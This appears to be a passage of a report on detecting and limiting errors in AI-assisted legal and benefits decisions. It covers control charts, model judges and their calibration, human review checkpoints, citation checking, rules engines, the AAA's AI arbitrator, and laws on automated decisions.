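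Any of these charts can raise an alarm because the cases have changed. *Risk adjusted EWMA control chart based on support vector machine* notes this problem in surgery, where a standard cumulative sum may react to sicker patients instead of worse operations. Using separate charts for different types of case reduces the problem. Sibanda and Sibanda (2007), in *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, used data from 2001 to 2004 as the baseline for monitoring newborns' health in 2005, and separated first-time mothers from the others. But every additional chart adds false alarms. An agency with 20 separate charts like the first one in the table would have a false alarm about every four months instead of every six years.

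The agency also needs an accurate estimate of its normal error rate. If it had estimated 3% when the true rate was 4%, the 14-error limit would produce a false alarm about every 32 weeks.

Repeated testing can also mislead a manager who uses a looser standard. If she runs an independent test every week for a year, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 93%. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) simulated a monitor that repeated such a test after every new result. The monitor raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs on one set of data and 67% on another, although nothing had changed in any of the runs.

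### Using a language model to check every output

Having people check every decision is expensive. At 20 minutes each, checking 5,000 decisions would take nearly 1,700 hours. A model judge can grade them for far less. Li puts the cost of a strong judge at about $0.0016 per short item. If a legal file were a hundred times as long and the price rose in proportion, grading all 5,000 would cost about $780 a week.

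But a judge's raw count is not an error rate. Let d be its detection rate, f the share of correct decisions it wrongly flags, and e the true error rate. The share of decisions it flags is then:

share flagged = f + (d − f) × e

If the judge catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of correct decisions, it flags 7.25% of all decisions when the error rate is 3%, and 9.5% when the error rate doubles to 6%. The flag rate would rise by the same amount with no decline in quality if the judge became slightly stricter and wrongly flagged 7.3% of correct decisions.

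Luo and Gao (2026), in *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents*, call d − f the net detection rate and use it as their main measure of a judge's quality. A value of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than chance. Luo and Gao work at Meta, where model judges grade the AI agents that answer customers' questions for businesses. One group of judges had been in use for over a year before the company first compared them with audited human labels. Until then, the measurements of individual components had looked acceptable. In the comparison, the judges' net detection rate was −0.022 on failures caused by the agent and 0.299 on failures caused by missing business information, which is weak but not useless.

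### Keeping the judge calibrated

An office can correct an automated judge's error count by having people check a smaller number of decisions. Suppose the judge flags 8% of all 5,000 decisions as wrong. In a random sample of 200, it flags 7%, but people find that only 3% are wrong. The judge's figure is four points too high in the sample, so the office subtracts four points from 8% and estimates an error rate of 4%. If the judge usually agrees with people, this estimate is more precise than one based on the 200 human checks alone.

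*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) applies this idea to alarms. Its experiments measured how long a monitor took to detect a decline after the questions given to a small AI model were made harder partway through. Adding model-generated labels to a limited number of human labels significantly shortened the average delay. The decline was artificial, and the questions were not about law.

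As with the elusion test, the human sample has to include decisions that the judge did not flag. A random sample may also contain too few of the rarer cases. In an example from Jarmak, only 20 of 1,000 outputs have clear defects, so a random sample of 100 would contain about two, and missing one would change the judge's measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. An office can check extra rare cases and then weight the results to match its normal work.

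Regular human checks can show when the judge's marks no longer match people's, but collecting enough of them may take weeks. Li proposes a faster method that uses 200 old items with fixed human marks. The current judge marks one of the old items again after every five new ones. A decline in the system's work cannot affect these old items, so if the judge's marks on them shift, the judge has changed.

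Li's alarm works like betting that the judge has changed. There are ten series of bets, one for each of five marking criteria in each direction, stricter or more lenient, and the alarm sounds if any series multiplies its starting stake by 100. If the judge has not changed, the bets are fair, and each series has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching that level. The total chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 10%, however often someone checks.

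Li tested this on AI chat responses and on summaries, replacing one Gemini model with another as the judge. The method detected the change in all 60 runs on the responses and in 50 of 60 on the summaries. With only 50 old items, checked a quarter as often, it detected the change in four of 60 runs on each. A small calibration set can therefore give false reassurance.

The new judge was more lenient, which is more dangerous than a stricter one for an office watching for decline. Li also gave the original judge a stricter prompt. In the best configuration, the method correctly identified the judge as the source of the change in 110 of 120 runs on the chat responses and in every run on the summaries. When the judge and the system changed together, the method attributed the change only to the judge, so the office would have to recalibrate before it could measure the system again.

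### Human and model reviewers working separately

Evidence about maintaining model judges in daily use comes from business and recommendation systems, not legal work. At Meta, a person and a model judge independently label each sampled conversation. Their label stands if they agree; otherwise, a stronger reviewer sees both labels and the model's reasoning before deciding. In two comparisons reported by Luo and Gao, the combined process correctly determined whether the task was completed 82.1% and 81.7% of the time, compared with 75.6% and 75.0% for the model judge alone and 67.9% and 75.0% for people alone.

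These results have no margins of error, and nobody looks again when the person and the judge make the same mistake. Meta partly addresses this second problem by having its best reviewers audit a sample of the final labels. A law firm could similarly ask a partner to check some of the memos that both the associate and the judge had passed.

Over four and a half months, both the judges and the human reviewers improved on all four measures that Luo and Gao tracked. The audits led to clearer guidelines and retraining as well as changes to the judges, so it is impossible to say which helped most. Progress stopped over the following ten weeks.

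Netflix checks its automated judge each week on a sample of about 300 explanations, each marked by at least three people. Kong and colleagues treat the majority view as correct and score the judge and each person against it. An alert goes off if the judge's score falls more than two standard deviations below the people's average. Comparing the judge with people allows for hard weeks, when people disagree more.

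This rule also makes the test easier for the judge when a human reviewer is careless. If three reviewers score 96%, 92% and 88%, the average is 92%, the standard deviation is four points, and the judge must reach 84%. If they score 96%, 94% and 74%, the judge must reach only about 64%. An office using this rule should first check whether its own reviewers have become less reliable. The Netflix judge never fell below the limit during a five-week test, so nobody knows how well the alert would work in practice.

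### Appeals, complaints and overrides

People outside the workflow also find errors, and collecting their reports takes little effort. These reports are useful alongside a live sample but can't adequately replace it.

| Signal | Delay | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals | Weeks or months | Few people appeal, and those who wrongly receive a benefit have no reason to |
| Reversals | Months or years | They cover only the appeals that someone has decided |
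| Complaints and calls | Days or weeks | They come from people who notice the error and know whom to contact |
| Overrides by reviewers | None | They depend on the reviewers as well as the software |

Reversals are persuasive evidence because an independent person has examined the case, but an office can easily count them under the wrong month. If a tribunal reverses a January decision in September, the reversal is evidence about the system as it was in January. But when the office plots reversals by the date of the original decision, recent months look too good because many of their appeals are still pending. The office can correct for this by comparing decisions at the same age, such as January's and February's decisions six months after each was made.

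Complaints come faster when the harm is obvious, as it was when HMRC suspended child benefit payments. Luo and Gao warn that user feedback can be sparse and come mostly from a small group. A sudden rise in complaints is a good reason to check a sample at once, but a lack of complaints is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

The override rate is the share of outputs that reviewers change or reject. This rate can fall because the software makes fewer errors or because reviewers catch fewer of them. Suppose software makes errors in 5% of 1,000 drafts, and reviewers catch 80% of the errors and never override a correct draft. They override 40 drafts and miss 10 errors. Overrides would fall to 20 if the error rate halved to 2.5% and reviewers still caught 80% of errors, and they would then miss five. Overrides would also fall to 20 if the error rate stayed at 5% but reviewers caught only 40% of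 errors, and they would then miss 30.

An override rate near zero may mean that the decisions are sound or that reviewers are missing errors. Deliberately inserting errors or checking a live sample of signed decisions can show which. In a similar case at Meta, human labels eventually stopped disagreeing with the audit, and Luo and Gao treated the reviewers' accuracy from then on as "unmeasurable rather than perfect".

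### What to do after an alarm

An alarm is useful only if someone has the authority to act on it. An office should decide beforehand who can stop or restrict the workflow, and what will happen to new cases if they do. A full stop is not always necessary. For example, an agency could continue to pay approved claims while caseworkers recheck every refusal, because a wrongful refusal can leave someone unable to pay for food or rent.

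Staff then need to find out whether the system, the cases or the marking changed. Running the reference set on both the current and previous versions can help. If the old version still performs well, the office can return to it while it repairs the new one. Kong and colleagues keep Netflix's previous marking instructions for this reason. Returning to the old version will not help if the law has changed, because that version will be wrong too. It may also be impossible if the provider has withdrawn the old model.

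The decline probably began before the week of the alarm, so the next step is to estimate when. The last week in which the cumulative sum was zero gives a rough starting point. The system may already have been declining that week, because a single sample can look normal by chance. Even with an error rate of 6%, a sample of 200 decisions will contain nine errors or fewer almost a quarter of the time. Staff should therefore check more decisions from the preceding weeks and look in the system's records for a change that matches the estimated date.

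If the faulty period lasted three weeks, the agency issued 15,000 decisions, of which about 900 were wrong. Rechecking all 15,000 at 20 minutes each would take 5,000 hours. When staff know the cause, they can search for the decisions it could have affected, such as every refusal that relied on a particular exemption. When they don't know the cause, they can start with the decisions that do the most harm. They should not wait for appeals, because most of the Michigan fraud findings that the state later reversed had never been appealed.

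The office should tell the people affected before it finishes rechecking if they could lose money or a chance to appeal by waiting. A law firm may need to contact clients, opponents and the court about a document it has already filed. A useful notice identifies the decision and explains what might be wrong and what will happen next. The office should not ask people to prove an error that it can find in its own files.

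None of this is possible without records made at the time.

| Step | Records needed |
|---|---|
| Stop or restrict | The alarm rule, the date of the alarm, and the name of the person authorised to act |
| Find the last good version | Dated versions of the model, prompt, search index and rules, with their reference-set results |
| Find the start of the decline | Weekly sample results, the marking guide, and the version of any model judge |
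| Reopen decisions | The documents used, the software's draft, the signed version, and the system version that produced it |
| Notify people | Current contact details, the date and effect of each decision, and any deadline for appeal |

Recording which system version produced each decision is particularly valuable. Without that record, an agency that has only a list of software updates may have to recheck several weeks of unaffected work. The agency also needs both the software's original draft and the signed version, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the software or a reviewer introduced an error.

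Keeping full drafts creates a second copy of sensitive information, so a firm or agency may have good reasons to delete the drafts after a fixed period. That period should be longer than it usually takes to discover errors. If appeals take nine months and the office deletes its drafts after three, it will have lost the evidence by the time a tribunal finds the mistake.

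## Which checkpoints can stop an error before the decision takes effect?

A control chart signals a problem only after some faulty decisions have gone out. A checkpoint acts earlier, on the individual case. It is a planned point where work stops, or someone examines it, until it meets a stated condition. Checking everything thoroughly can take as much time as the software saved. *Human-in-the-loop*, an article by the law firm Macfarlanes, warns that checks that don't suit the task can reduce the benefits of AI. An office therefore needs to know which errors each type of checkpoint catches and how much time it takes.

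### Choosing which cases people review

In review by stakes, people check the cases where a mistake would do the most harm. In *Governing agentic AI in legal practice*, Walker argues that firms must decide where AI may act, where a person must oversee it, and where to exclude it. Retrieving a document carries little risk, while approving a letter to a client may need to stay off limits to AI. He also warns that a simple automation can gradually take on riskier work, so firms have to keep revisiting these categories. His article is an opinion piece and offers no data.

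Confidence-based review sends a case to a person when the software reports low confidence or gives different answers across repeated runs. This can catch errors caused by a blurred scan or an ambiguous form, but not errors the software makes with high confidence or repeats in every run. In the Indian contract law test, Meta AI rated its confidence as high for all 19 of its wrong answers. Claude Opus failed seven questions about the spacecraft statute in all 70 further attempts, so checking for inconsistent answers would not have flagged any of them.

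In the earlier example, 1,000 cases contain 50 errors, and reviewers have time for 200 cases and catch 80% of the errors they see. A random 200 cases would contain about 10 errors, while a good flag might select 200 that contain 30. To compare these methods with review by stakes, we assume that an error costs the person affected $5,000 in the 200 most serious cases and $500 in the rest, that errors are equally common in both groups, and that the flag does not depend on the stakes.

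| How the office chooses 200 cases | Errors in them | Caught | Missed | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 10 | 8 | 42 | $11,200 |
| By a confidence flag | 30 | 24 | 26 | $33,600 |
| By stakes | 10 | 8 | 42 | $40,000 |

The flag catches three times as many errors as review by stakes but prevents less harm, because most of the errors it finds are minor. If the harm per error differed less between the two groups, the flag would prevent more harm than review by stakes. An office that counts errors without considering how much harm they cause can't choose sensibly between the two methods.

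Of the 26 errors that get through, six are in flagged cases that reviewers read. The other 20 are in the 800 cases that nobody reads, so the reviewers' results don't include them. If an update made the software overconfident, the flagged cases might contain only 10 errors and the unflagged ones 40. Reviewers would then catch eight errors instead of 24. A manager might conclude that the software had improved, although missed errors would have risen from 26 to 42.

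A random audit of the unflagged cases would expose the problem once the office had combined results from several batches. Checking 50 of the 800 in every batch would add a quarter to the reviewers' work and catch few errors directly, but without the audit the office cannot tell whether the flag works.

### Deciding before seeing the machine's answer

A reviewer who sees the software's draft first may shift her decision towards it, as the Greek teachers did with the proposed marks. One remedy is to have her record her own decision and a short reason before the system shows her the draft. She then compares the two, and the system logs any change of mind. Alternatively, the office can give the file to a second reader who never sees the draft, and have someone else compare that reader's decision with it.

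Both designs can catch an omission, because the reader searches the file and the law herself instead of looking for faults in a finished text. They can also catch a misapplied rule, but they generate many disagreements. Suppose that in 1,000 yes-or-no decisions the software is wrong 5% of the time and the reader 10% of the time, and that their mistakes are independent. They will disagree in 140 cases, and the software will be wrong in only 45 of them. In another five cases both will give the same wrong answer, so the comparison will miss the error.

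If the reader's answer always prevailed, the number of errors would rise from 50 to 100. A disagreement should therefore prompt someone to check the case again, ideally without knowing which answer came from the software. A reader who is less accurate than the software is a realistic assumption, because the law students in the Los Angeles experiment were less accurate alone than the court's default-judgment assistant.

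The main drawback of making reviewers record their own view before they see the draft is that a person has to do the whole job again. At 20 minutes a case, 1,000 cases would take about 333 hours, not counting time to settle disagreements, so most offices could do this only for high-stakes work or a sample. A hurried reviewer may also type a perfunctory first view just to unlock the draft.

A second reader needs the original papers to check a decision independently. If she works from the software's summary of the facts, and it gives the warehouse worker's last day as 12 January, she will refuse the claim too. The original papers include the payslip that contradicts the employer's record.

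### Tying each statement to quoted evidence

An office can require the software to attach a quotation and a link to every factual statement. The default-judgment assistant does this for each legal requirement. A simple program can confirm that the quoted words appear in the document, and a reviewer can then read the passage in seconds instead of searching the file. An invented witness would be easy to catch, because no page of the transcript would contain her testimony.

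*When Citations Mislead?* (2026) is a benchmark that tests whether models can check claims about court decisions. About a quarter of its 3,396 claims concern something the decision does not contain. Some add a plausible detail, such as the length of a defendant's sentence or the date of a motion. Others state that the court declined to address an argument that the decision never discusses. Requiring a separate quotation for each such detail would expose both kinds of error, because there is no passage to quote.

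A genuine quotation can still support a wrong conclusion. For example, the software could quote the employer's record accurately and still get the worker's last day wrong. A quotation also doesn't show what the software left out, such as an exception two paragraphs later.

The link between a rule and its source clause can also be wrong. In the rules engine that Simpson and colleagues sell, a language model labels each rule with the clause it came from, and a program checks the label. If the label is missing or invalid, the program looks for a clause with a similar meaning and may choose a closely related but incorrect one. Leaving the link blank might serve a reviewer better, because she is less likely to look further when a link seems plausible.

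### Automatic citation checking

Citation checking is the most obvious candidate for automation because much of it is looking things up. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Princeton University researchers Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) sorted the citation errors they found in real court filings into five types, then tested how well AI systems could find them. The last column of the table gives the results for OpenAI's GPT-5 when it could search legal databases and the web.

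| Type of error | What a check requires | Errors GPT-5 found |
|---|---|---|
| The cited case does not exist | A database search | More than 80% |
| The name and the reference belong to different cases | A database search | More than 80% |
| The page number is wrong | The text with its official page numbers | 52.8% |
| The quoted words are not in the case | The full text | 95.2% |
| The case does not support the claim | The full text and legal judgement | 83.2% |

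Software can check for the first two types by looking up the reference, and can check a quotation by comparing it with the text. Page numbers are harder to check because free databases often lack the official ones, which commercial publishers control. About a fifth of the opinions the AI systems retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers.

Whether a case supports a claim is a different kind of question, because a lawyer may have to decide whether a remark was essential to the ruling or whether a later fact distinguishes the two disputes. The 83.2% probably overstates how well software can do this. The researchers created some of the test errors by altering correct statements of law to make them false, and these may be easier to spot than a lawyer's slight exaggeration. Other errors came from an older set of 300 AI-written statements about what a case had decided. Because 258 of those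 statements were wrong, a system could find every error in the set by rejecting all 300.

The full benchmark has 1,300 items, including 1,000 excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers had modern AI tools. The researchers inserted errors into half of those excerpts and tested the systems on 390 of the 1,300 items. The last column is calculated from the published rates.

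| System | Errors found | Flags that were correct | False alarms for every 100 real errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 without search | 58.2% | 36.9% | about 100 |
| GPT-5 with search | 84.4% | 40.8% | about 122 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 66.9% | 16.9% | about 329 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 62.8% | 76.1% | about 20 |

A firm that reads every flag might prefer GPT-5 because it misses fewer errors, while a court clerk with thousands of filings might prefer Claude Code because it raises few false alarms. Ordinary briefs contain far fewer errors than the test excerpts did, so an even larger share of the flags would be false in practice.

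Many false alarms came from gaps in the data. The test included 132 correct citations that returned no result in CourtListener, a free database. Gemini flagged 65.9% of them as errors and GPT-5 flagged 25%, partly because GPT-5 tried other sources more often. A useful tool should therefore report "not found" separately from "does not exist". The distinction matters most for people without a lawyer, who may not be able to afford a commercial database to prove that a case is real.

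Thorough checking also takes many steps. GPT-5 used an average of 15.3 steps per excerpt and reached the limit of 30 on 29.5% of them, often after repeating a search that had already failed. For 36.7% of the missed errors that Liu and colleagues analysed, the system ran out of steps before it finished checking. The median excerpt had only two citations, whereas the longest brief they collected had more than 1,000. An office should treat an unfinished check as a failure.

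The systems also found more than ten mistakes that lawyers had made without AI, so they are useful even in a firm that bans AI drafting. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson describe a brief that cited volume 216 of a law report instead of volume 276.

A citation check is valid only for the version it examined. Jarmak recommends recording which version of the software passed a test, and a law firm could do the same with briefs. Any edit to a checked brief would then invalidate the check. This would have stopped the Louisiana lawyer from filing an AI-revised draft after his clerk had checked only the earlier one.

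### Rules compiled into tested code

For decisions that follow detailed rules, an office can keep the language model out of the final step. A model, a programmer or both translate the regulation into code, and experts test the code. Ordinary software then applies it to each case, so the same facts always produce the same answer.

Simpson and colleagues built their rules engine for exception chains, in which one exception overrides another. Their invented spacecraft statute requires pilots to have 500 flight hours and a licence. People aged 60 or over are exempt, except on orbital missions, but anyone with 1,000 hours is always exempt. As a formula, a pilot qualifies if:

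A or (B and not C) or D

A means having 500 hours and a licence, B means being at least 60, C means the mission is orbital, and D means having at least 1,000 hours. A 59-year-old with 1,000 hours and no licence qualifies through D. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 both rejected this person in all three attempts, apparently because they treated the experience exemption as dependent on age.

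The engine gave the expected answer in all 225 test cases, which covered the spacecraft statute, an insurance policy and two requirements for British citizenship. But the expected answers came from the same rules Simpson and colleagues wrote for the engine, so the perfect score shows that it applied the rules consistently but doesn't show that they were right. A non-lawyer wrote the insurance cases, and no insurance professional checked them. By April, Claude Opus 4.7 also scored perfectly on the spacecraft and insurance cases.

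A better test used nine tasks from LegalBench, a public collection of legal reasoning problems. Simpson and colleagues chose three tasks because their multi-part rules suited the engine, and picked the other six at random.

| Correct answers | Rules engine | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three chosen tasks, 99 cases | 96 | 75 | 88 | 89 |
| Six random tasks, 850 cases | 804 | 796 | 791 | 506 |

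The engine was significantly more accurate than each model across all nine tasks. On the six random tasks, its lead over the two Claude models was not statistically significant, and GPT-5.4's low score came largely from how the prompt presented examples. The engine's clearest advantage over the Claude models is therefore on the three tasks chosen to suit it. Simpson and colleagues had also seen those test cases while adjusting the guidance for the engine.

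In the LegalBench test, a language model still had to read each case and extract the facts before the engine could apply the rule. On the task of deciding whether a statement is hearsay under a rule of evidence, adding the engine raised Claude Sonnet's accuracy by 13.8 percentage points but Claude Opus 4.7's by only 3.2. The engine may improve accuracy less as models get better, although it would still make applying the rule predictable.

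The proposed safeguards apply mainly when someone writes or changes the rules. A program checks that each rule cites a real clause, and a language model checks the draft rules for problems. Legal experts then supply ordinary, borderline and exceptional test cases with known answers. The rules must pass every test before anyone uses them, and staff rerun the old tests after each revision. Experts can also read the rules, but the system relies mainly on the tests.

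Simpson and colleagues leave open whether the model that writes the rules might produce wrong rules that pass the experts' tests by coincidence if it changes without notice. For instance, a benefit may require at least 12 weeks of work, while the code requires more than 12. Test cases with 10 and 15 weeks would still give the right answers, and only a case with exactly 12 weeks would reveal the mistake.

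Writing and testing the rules is expensive, but applying them costs almost nothing. The design suits dates, amounts and listed exceptions better than a standard such as "good cause". It is also dangerous if a rule is wrong, as Michigan's wage-averaging rule caused harm when applied exactly as written. Simpson and colleagues' company is testing its system on UK immigration cases, with solicitors making the decisions.

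### Releasing a system in stages

A staged release starts with a few cases of one type, and the office expands it only after checking the results. Capping the number of cases limits how many people an unknown fault can affect, though it doesn't make any single decision more accurate. Suppose an agency's software has a 5% error rate that nobody notices for three weeks. At 5,000 decisions a week it makes 750 errors, while at 50 a week it makes seven or eight. HMRC used this approach when it relaunched its travel-data enquiries with a weekly cap.

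Starting with a small caseload delays the full release and gives little information about rare errors. After four weeks at 50 decisions a week, the agency would have 200 results. Even if all were correct, the upper bound on the error rate would be 1.5% by the rule of three. To rule out an error rate above 0.5%, a manager would need 600 decisions, all correct, which would take 12 weeks. The early results can also understate the error rate if the first cases are the easiest or if the first claimants have not yet filed their challenges.

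Jarmak recommends widening an AI system's authority one type of action at a time, because success at one type is not evidence of success at another. Hundreds of good draft letters would justify letting the software draft more letters, but not letting it send them. The recommendation concerns systems that write software, but the reasoning also applies to legal work. The office should set the condition for each expansion in advance. Otherwise, the software may be given more authority just because the project plan scheduled it.

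### Giving people a chance to answer first

An agency can send its proposed decision to the person affected and wait for a reply before acting. This works best for catching factual errors. The warehouse worker knows she didn't leave her job before she started it, so a short letter quoting the two dates would let her point out the mistake. The notice has to give the facts and the reason for the decision, because if she is told only that she is "not eligible", she can't tell what to correct.

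A claimant without a lawyer is less likely to notice a misapplied rule or a missing precedent. Claimants also have no reason to report mistakes in their favour. Suppose that 30 of the 50 errors in a batch harm claimants and 20 benefit them. If half of the harmed claimants report the errors and the agency corrects all their cases, 35 errors remain.

While the agency waits for a reply to a notice, it may keep paying people who are not entitled to the money. It may also treat silence as agreement, even though the person may have moved, been ill or not understood the letter. Under Robodebt, people had a chance to explain the discrepancy, but the department expected them to disprove a debt it had never established. A notice is a useful checkpoint only if the agency has good evidence before sending it and still checks the file when nobody replies.

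California's tentative rulings give both sides a chance to contest a ruling in court before it becomes final. One side will usually dislike the ruling, which gives that side a reason to look up the cases it cites.

### The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator

In arbitration, a private alternative to court, both sides accept the decision, or award, of a neutral person. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a not-for-profit organisation that administers such disputes, has built a workflow that combines several of these checkpoints. The workflow opened in November 2025 for two-party construction disputes that the arbitrator can decide from documents alone (AAA-ICDR, 2025). Both sides must agree to use it. The AAA plans to add other industries, larger claims and disputes with more parties in later stages.

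AAA-ICDR's *AI Arbitrator*, the organisation's guide to the service, describes the following sequence.

| Step | What the software produces | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Summaries of each side's claims, exhibits and legal authorities | The parties, who confirm or edit them |
| 2 | A timeline and summaries of the whole case | The parties, who can send comments to the arbitrator |
| 3 | Summaries of the key issues | The arbitrator, who reviews and edits them |
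| 4 | An analysis of each key issue | The arbitrator, who gives the software feedback |
| 5 | A draft award | The arbitrator, who revises, finalises and issues it |

The first two steps are a strong check on the facts, because the parties know the dispute and have opposite interests. A contractor will notice if the summary leaves out an unpaid invoice. But the parties never see the analyses or the draft award, so only the arbitrator can catch a misapplied rule or an unsupported citation before the award takes effect. Showing both sides the draft, as with a tentative ruling, would add a second check on the reasoning, but they might then argue the case again, which could use up much of the time saved.

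The AAA reports that early cases finished 20–25% faster and cost at least 35% less. Before the launch, AAA president Bridget McCormack estimated that cases would take 25–30% less time and cost 30–50% less, according to LawNext's *AAA Readies November Launch of AI-Powered Arbitrator for Construction Disputes* (2025). *The AI Arbitrator*, an analysis by the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, treats the AAA's figures as expected savings that still have to be sustained. The AAA offers the service, and its figures don't measure accuracy or how often arbitrators change a draft.

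LawNext also reports that arbitrators who tested the system read case materials 30–50% faster than usual and remained confident in the outcomes. Faster reading could mean that the summaries are good or that the arbitrators read less of the evidence. Their confidence doesn't show which, because a reviewer who misses an error feels as confident as one who had no error to find. Adding known errors to test cases and counting how many the arbitrators catch would provide better evidence.

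The AAA insists that the arbitrator issues the decision and does not just review the software's work. Yet LawNext quotes Didia, an AAA executive, as saying, "The AI is issuing an award, but the human is validating it." The difference matters if arbitrators tend to accept what the software produces. Omer Er, a lawyer quoted in Mealey's International Arbitration Report's *International Arbitration Experts Discuss The Use Of An AI Arbitrator*, wants the arbitrator to edit actively rather than be a "passive endorser". The software also learns from arbitrators' edits, so if they leave an error in place, it gets no correction for future cases.

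Parties can also lose their award if the arbitrator relies too heavily on AI. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* reports that a Canadian decision set one aside for this reason, and raises the question of how to detect overreliance when the text contains no obvious fabrications. A record of the arbitrator's changes to the draft would help, although an unchanged draft might have been correct. The record would be much more informative if the arbitrator had written down a provisional view before step 4.

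### Who can stop the workflow?

Finding an error achieves little if the decision is still issued. Jarmak distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection while still allowing the next step, from a gate, which prevents that step. In Judge Wingate's chambers, a docketing system that blocked any order without a recorded second review would have made the review procedure a gate.

Software can block a single document, but a designated person has to decide when to stop the whole workflow. That person must be able to halt new decisions without asking the manager whose targets depend on volume. They also need a deputy, a direct route for complaints from front-line staff, and a working way to switch the system off. HMRC had no senior official in charge of its whole travel-data project.

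A needless stop delays correct decisions along with wrong ones. If an agency issues 5,000 decisions in a five-day week, a two-day stop delays 2,000 of them. The person in charge may therefore hesitate, especially if she expects blame for a false alarm but not for waiting. The option of a partial stop makes her choice easier.

The office should also test the checkpoint. It can submit a harmless test document with a known fault, have a reviewer reject it, and then try to send it. If the document still goes out, the reviewer had no real power to stop it.

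### Combining checkpoints

Checkpoints work best together when each catches errors that the others miss. This table is a rough guide to the designs that examine individual cases, assuming that people do the work properly.

| Checkpoint | Fake citation | Case does not support claim | Omission | Wrong fact | Misapplied rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic citation check | Yes | Partly | No | No | No |
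| Quoted evidence | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| Reader who decides from the original file | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Compiled and tested rules | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Notice to the person affected | Rarely | Rarely | Partly | Yes | Rarely |

Suppose a batch contains 50 errors, and two checks each catch 80% of them. If the checks are independent, two errors will get past both on average. But suppose 40 of the errors are fake citations and 10 are omitted precedents. If both checks catch every fake citation but no omissions, 10 errors will get past both, and adding a third check of the same kind won't reduce that number.

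Suppose the office replaces the second check with a fresh legal search that finds half of the omissions and nothing else. This search catches only five of the 50 errors, or 10%, but it reduces the number missed from 10 to five. A manager who compared the two options by detection rate alone would choose the one that misses more errors.

AI systems from different companies can make the same mistake. Simpson and colleagues put 20 deliberately difficult insurance questions to four model set-ups, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic. Three of the four failed the same question, about damage caused while reaching a defective part. The project was large enough to qualify for extra cover, but the three set-ups overlooked that the claim had already failed an earlier condition. Only GPT-5.4 with extra reasoning switched on answered correctly.

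A majority vote among the four would therefore have approved an invalid claim. The three set-ups that approved it made only four mistakes in total on the 20 questions. If their mistakes had been independent, the chance of all three failing the same question would have been about 0.5%. One trick question is weak evidence, but it is a good reason not to treat agreement between models as proof.

People and software can also miss the same errors. Michigan's staff used the same wage-averaging rule as the software, so their approval added little protection against errors caused by that rule. Two citation checkers that search the same free database will both fail to find the page numbers missing from it. A second reader, a compiled rule and a quotation will all fail to catch the warehouse worker's impossible date if they rely on the employer's record, whereas a letter to the worker brings in new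 information.

An office can look for these gaps by planting errors in test cases at intake and recording which checkpoints catch each one. If two checkpoints always catch the same errors, the office can drop the more time-consuming one and spend the time saved on errors that neither caught.

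## What do the law and professional rules require?

The law requires few of these checkpoints. Most rules on automated legal decisions require a person to take part, to have the power to change the outcome, or to verify the output. Far fewer require anyone to measure how often the system is wrong once it is in use.

### A person must take part

Since May 2018, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them, as a refusal of unemployment benefit would. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly consented to, or that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their side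 and contest the result.

The word "solely" leaves a gap, because an agency could have a clerk approve whatever the software produced. The EU's Court of Justice closed part of this gap on 7 December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA calculates scores and lenders decide whom to lend to, so on a narrow reading SCHUFA made no decisions. The court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

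By the same reasoning, a fraud score that a contractor supplies to a benefits agency could count as the decision if caseworkers almost always follow it. The court did not say how often people must follow a score for it to count as the decision. The Wisconsin judges in the bail experiment followed their tool's recommendation 70% of the time, and it is unclear whether a European court would find that they drew strongly on it.

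California has gone further for arbitrators with Senate Bill 574, which Governor Newsom signed on 30 September 2026 and which takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), an arbitrator may not delegate "any part of their decisionmaking process" to generative AI. Arbitrators who want to rely on AI-generated information from outside the record must first tell the parties and, as far as practical, let them comment. Mayer Brown's *California Becomes First US State To Legislate Limits On AI Use* (2026) compares the ban with *ARIHQ v. Santé Québec*, in which the Quebec Superior Court annulled an award because the arbitrator had improperly delegated the decision to AI.

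The ban could conflict with the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator, which analyses each key issue and drafts the award before a person revises it. An arbitrator who uses it could break the ban, even after rewriting every page, if analysing an issue is part of deciding it. If only the final choice counts, the ban requires little beyond what arbitrators already do.

Lawyers face a similar uncertainty, since the same law forbids them to delegate "the practice of law" to generative AI. Mondaq's *California Enacts Rules Governing Lawyers’ Use Of Generative AI* (2026) notes that the law defines neither "delegate" nor "the practice of law". The article interprets the ban as allowing AI to help with research and drafting as long as a lawyer makes the legal judgments. That seems sensible, but courts will have to confirm it.

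SB 574 does not impose this ban on judges, although the R Street Institute described the version that passed the Senate in January 2026 as doing so. The final law only requires California's Judicial Council to revisit one of its standards on generative AI. According to Daily Journal, the state's courts had already adopted rules for their own use of the technology in late 2025.

### The person must be able to change the outcome

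Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act, which became law in June 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement". This test is meant to cover staff who approve everything. It could be hard to apply to cases like HMRC's travel-data exercise, in which staff made every suspension themselves but without the payroll evidence.

The same Act makes fully automated decisions easier to justify. If a decision doesn't use sensitive data, such as health records, an organisation can generally automate it fully as long as it informs people, lets them respond and contest the result, and provides human intervention on request. The UK therefore defines human involvement more strictly than the wording of Article 22 does, but places fewer restrictions on fully automated decisions.

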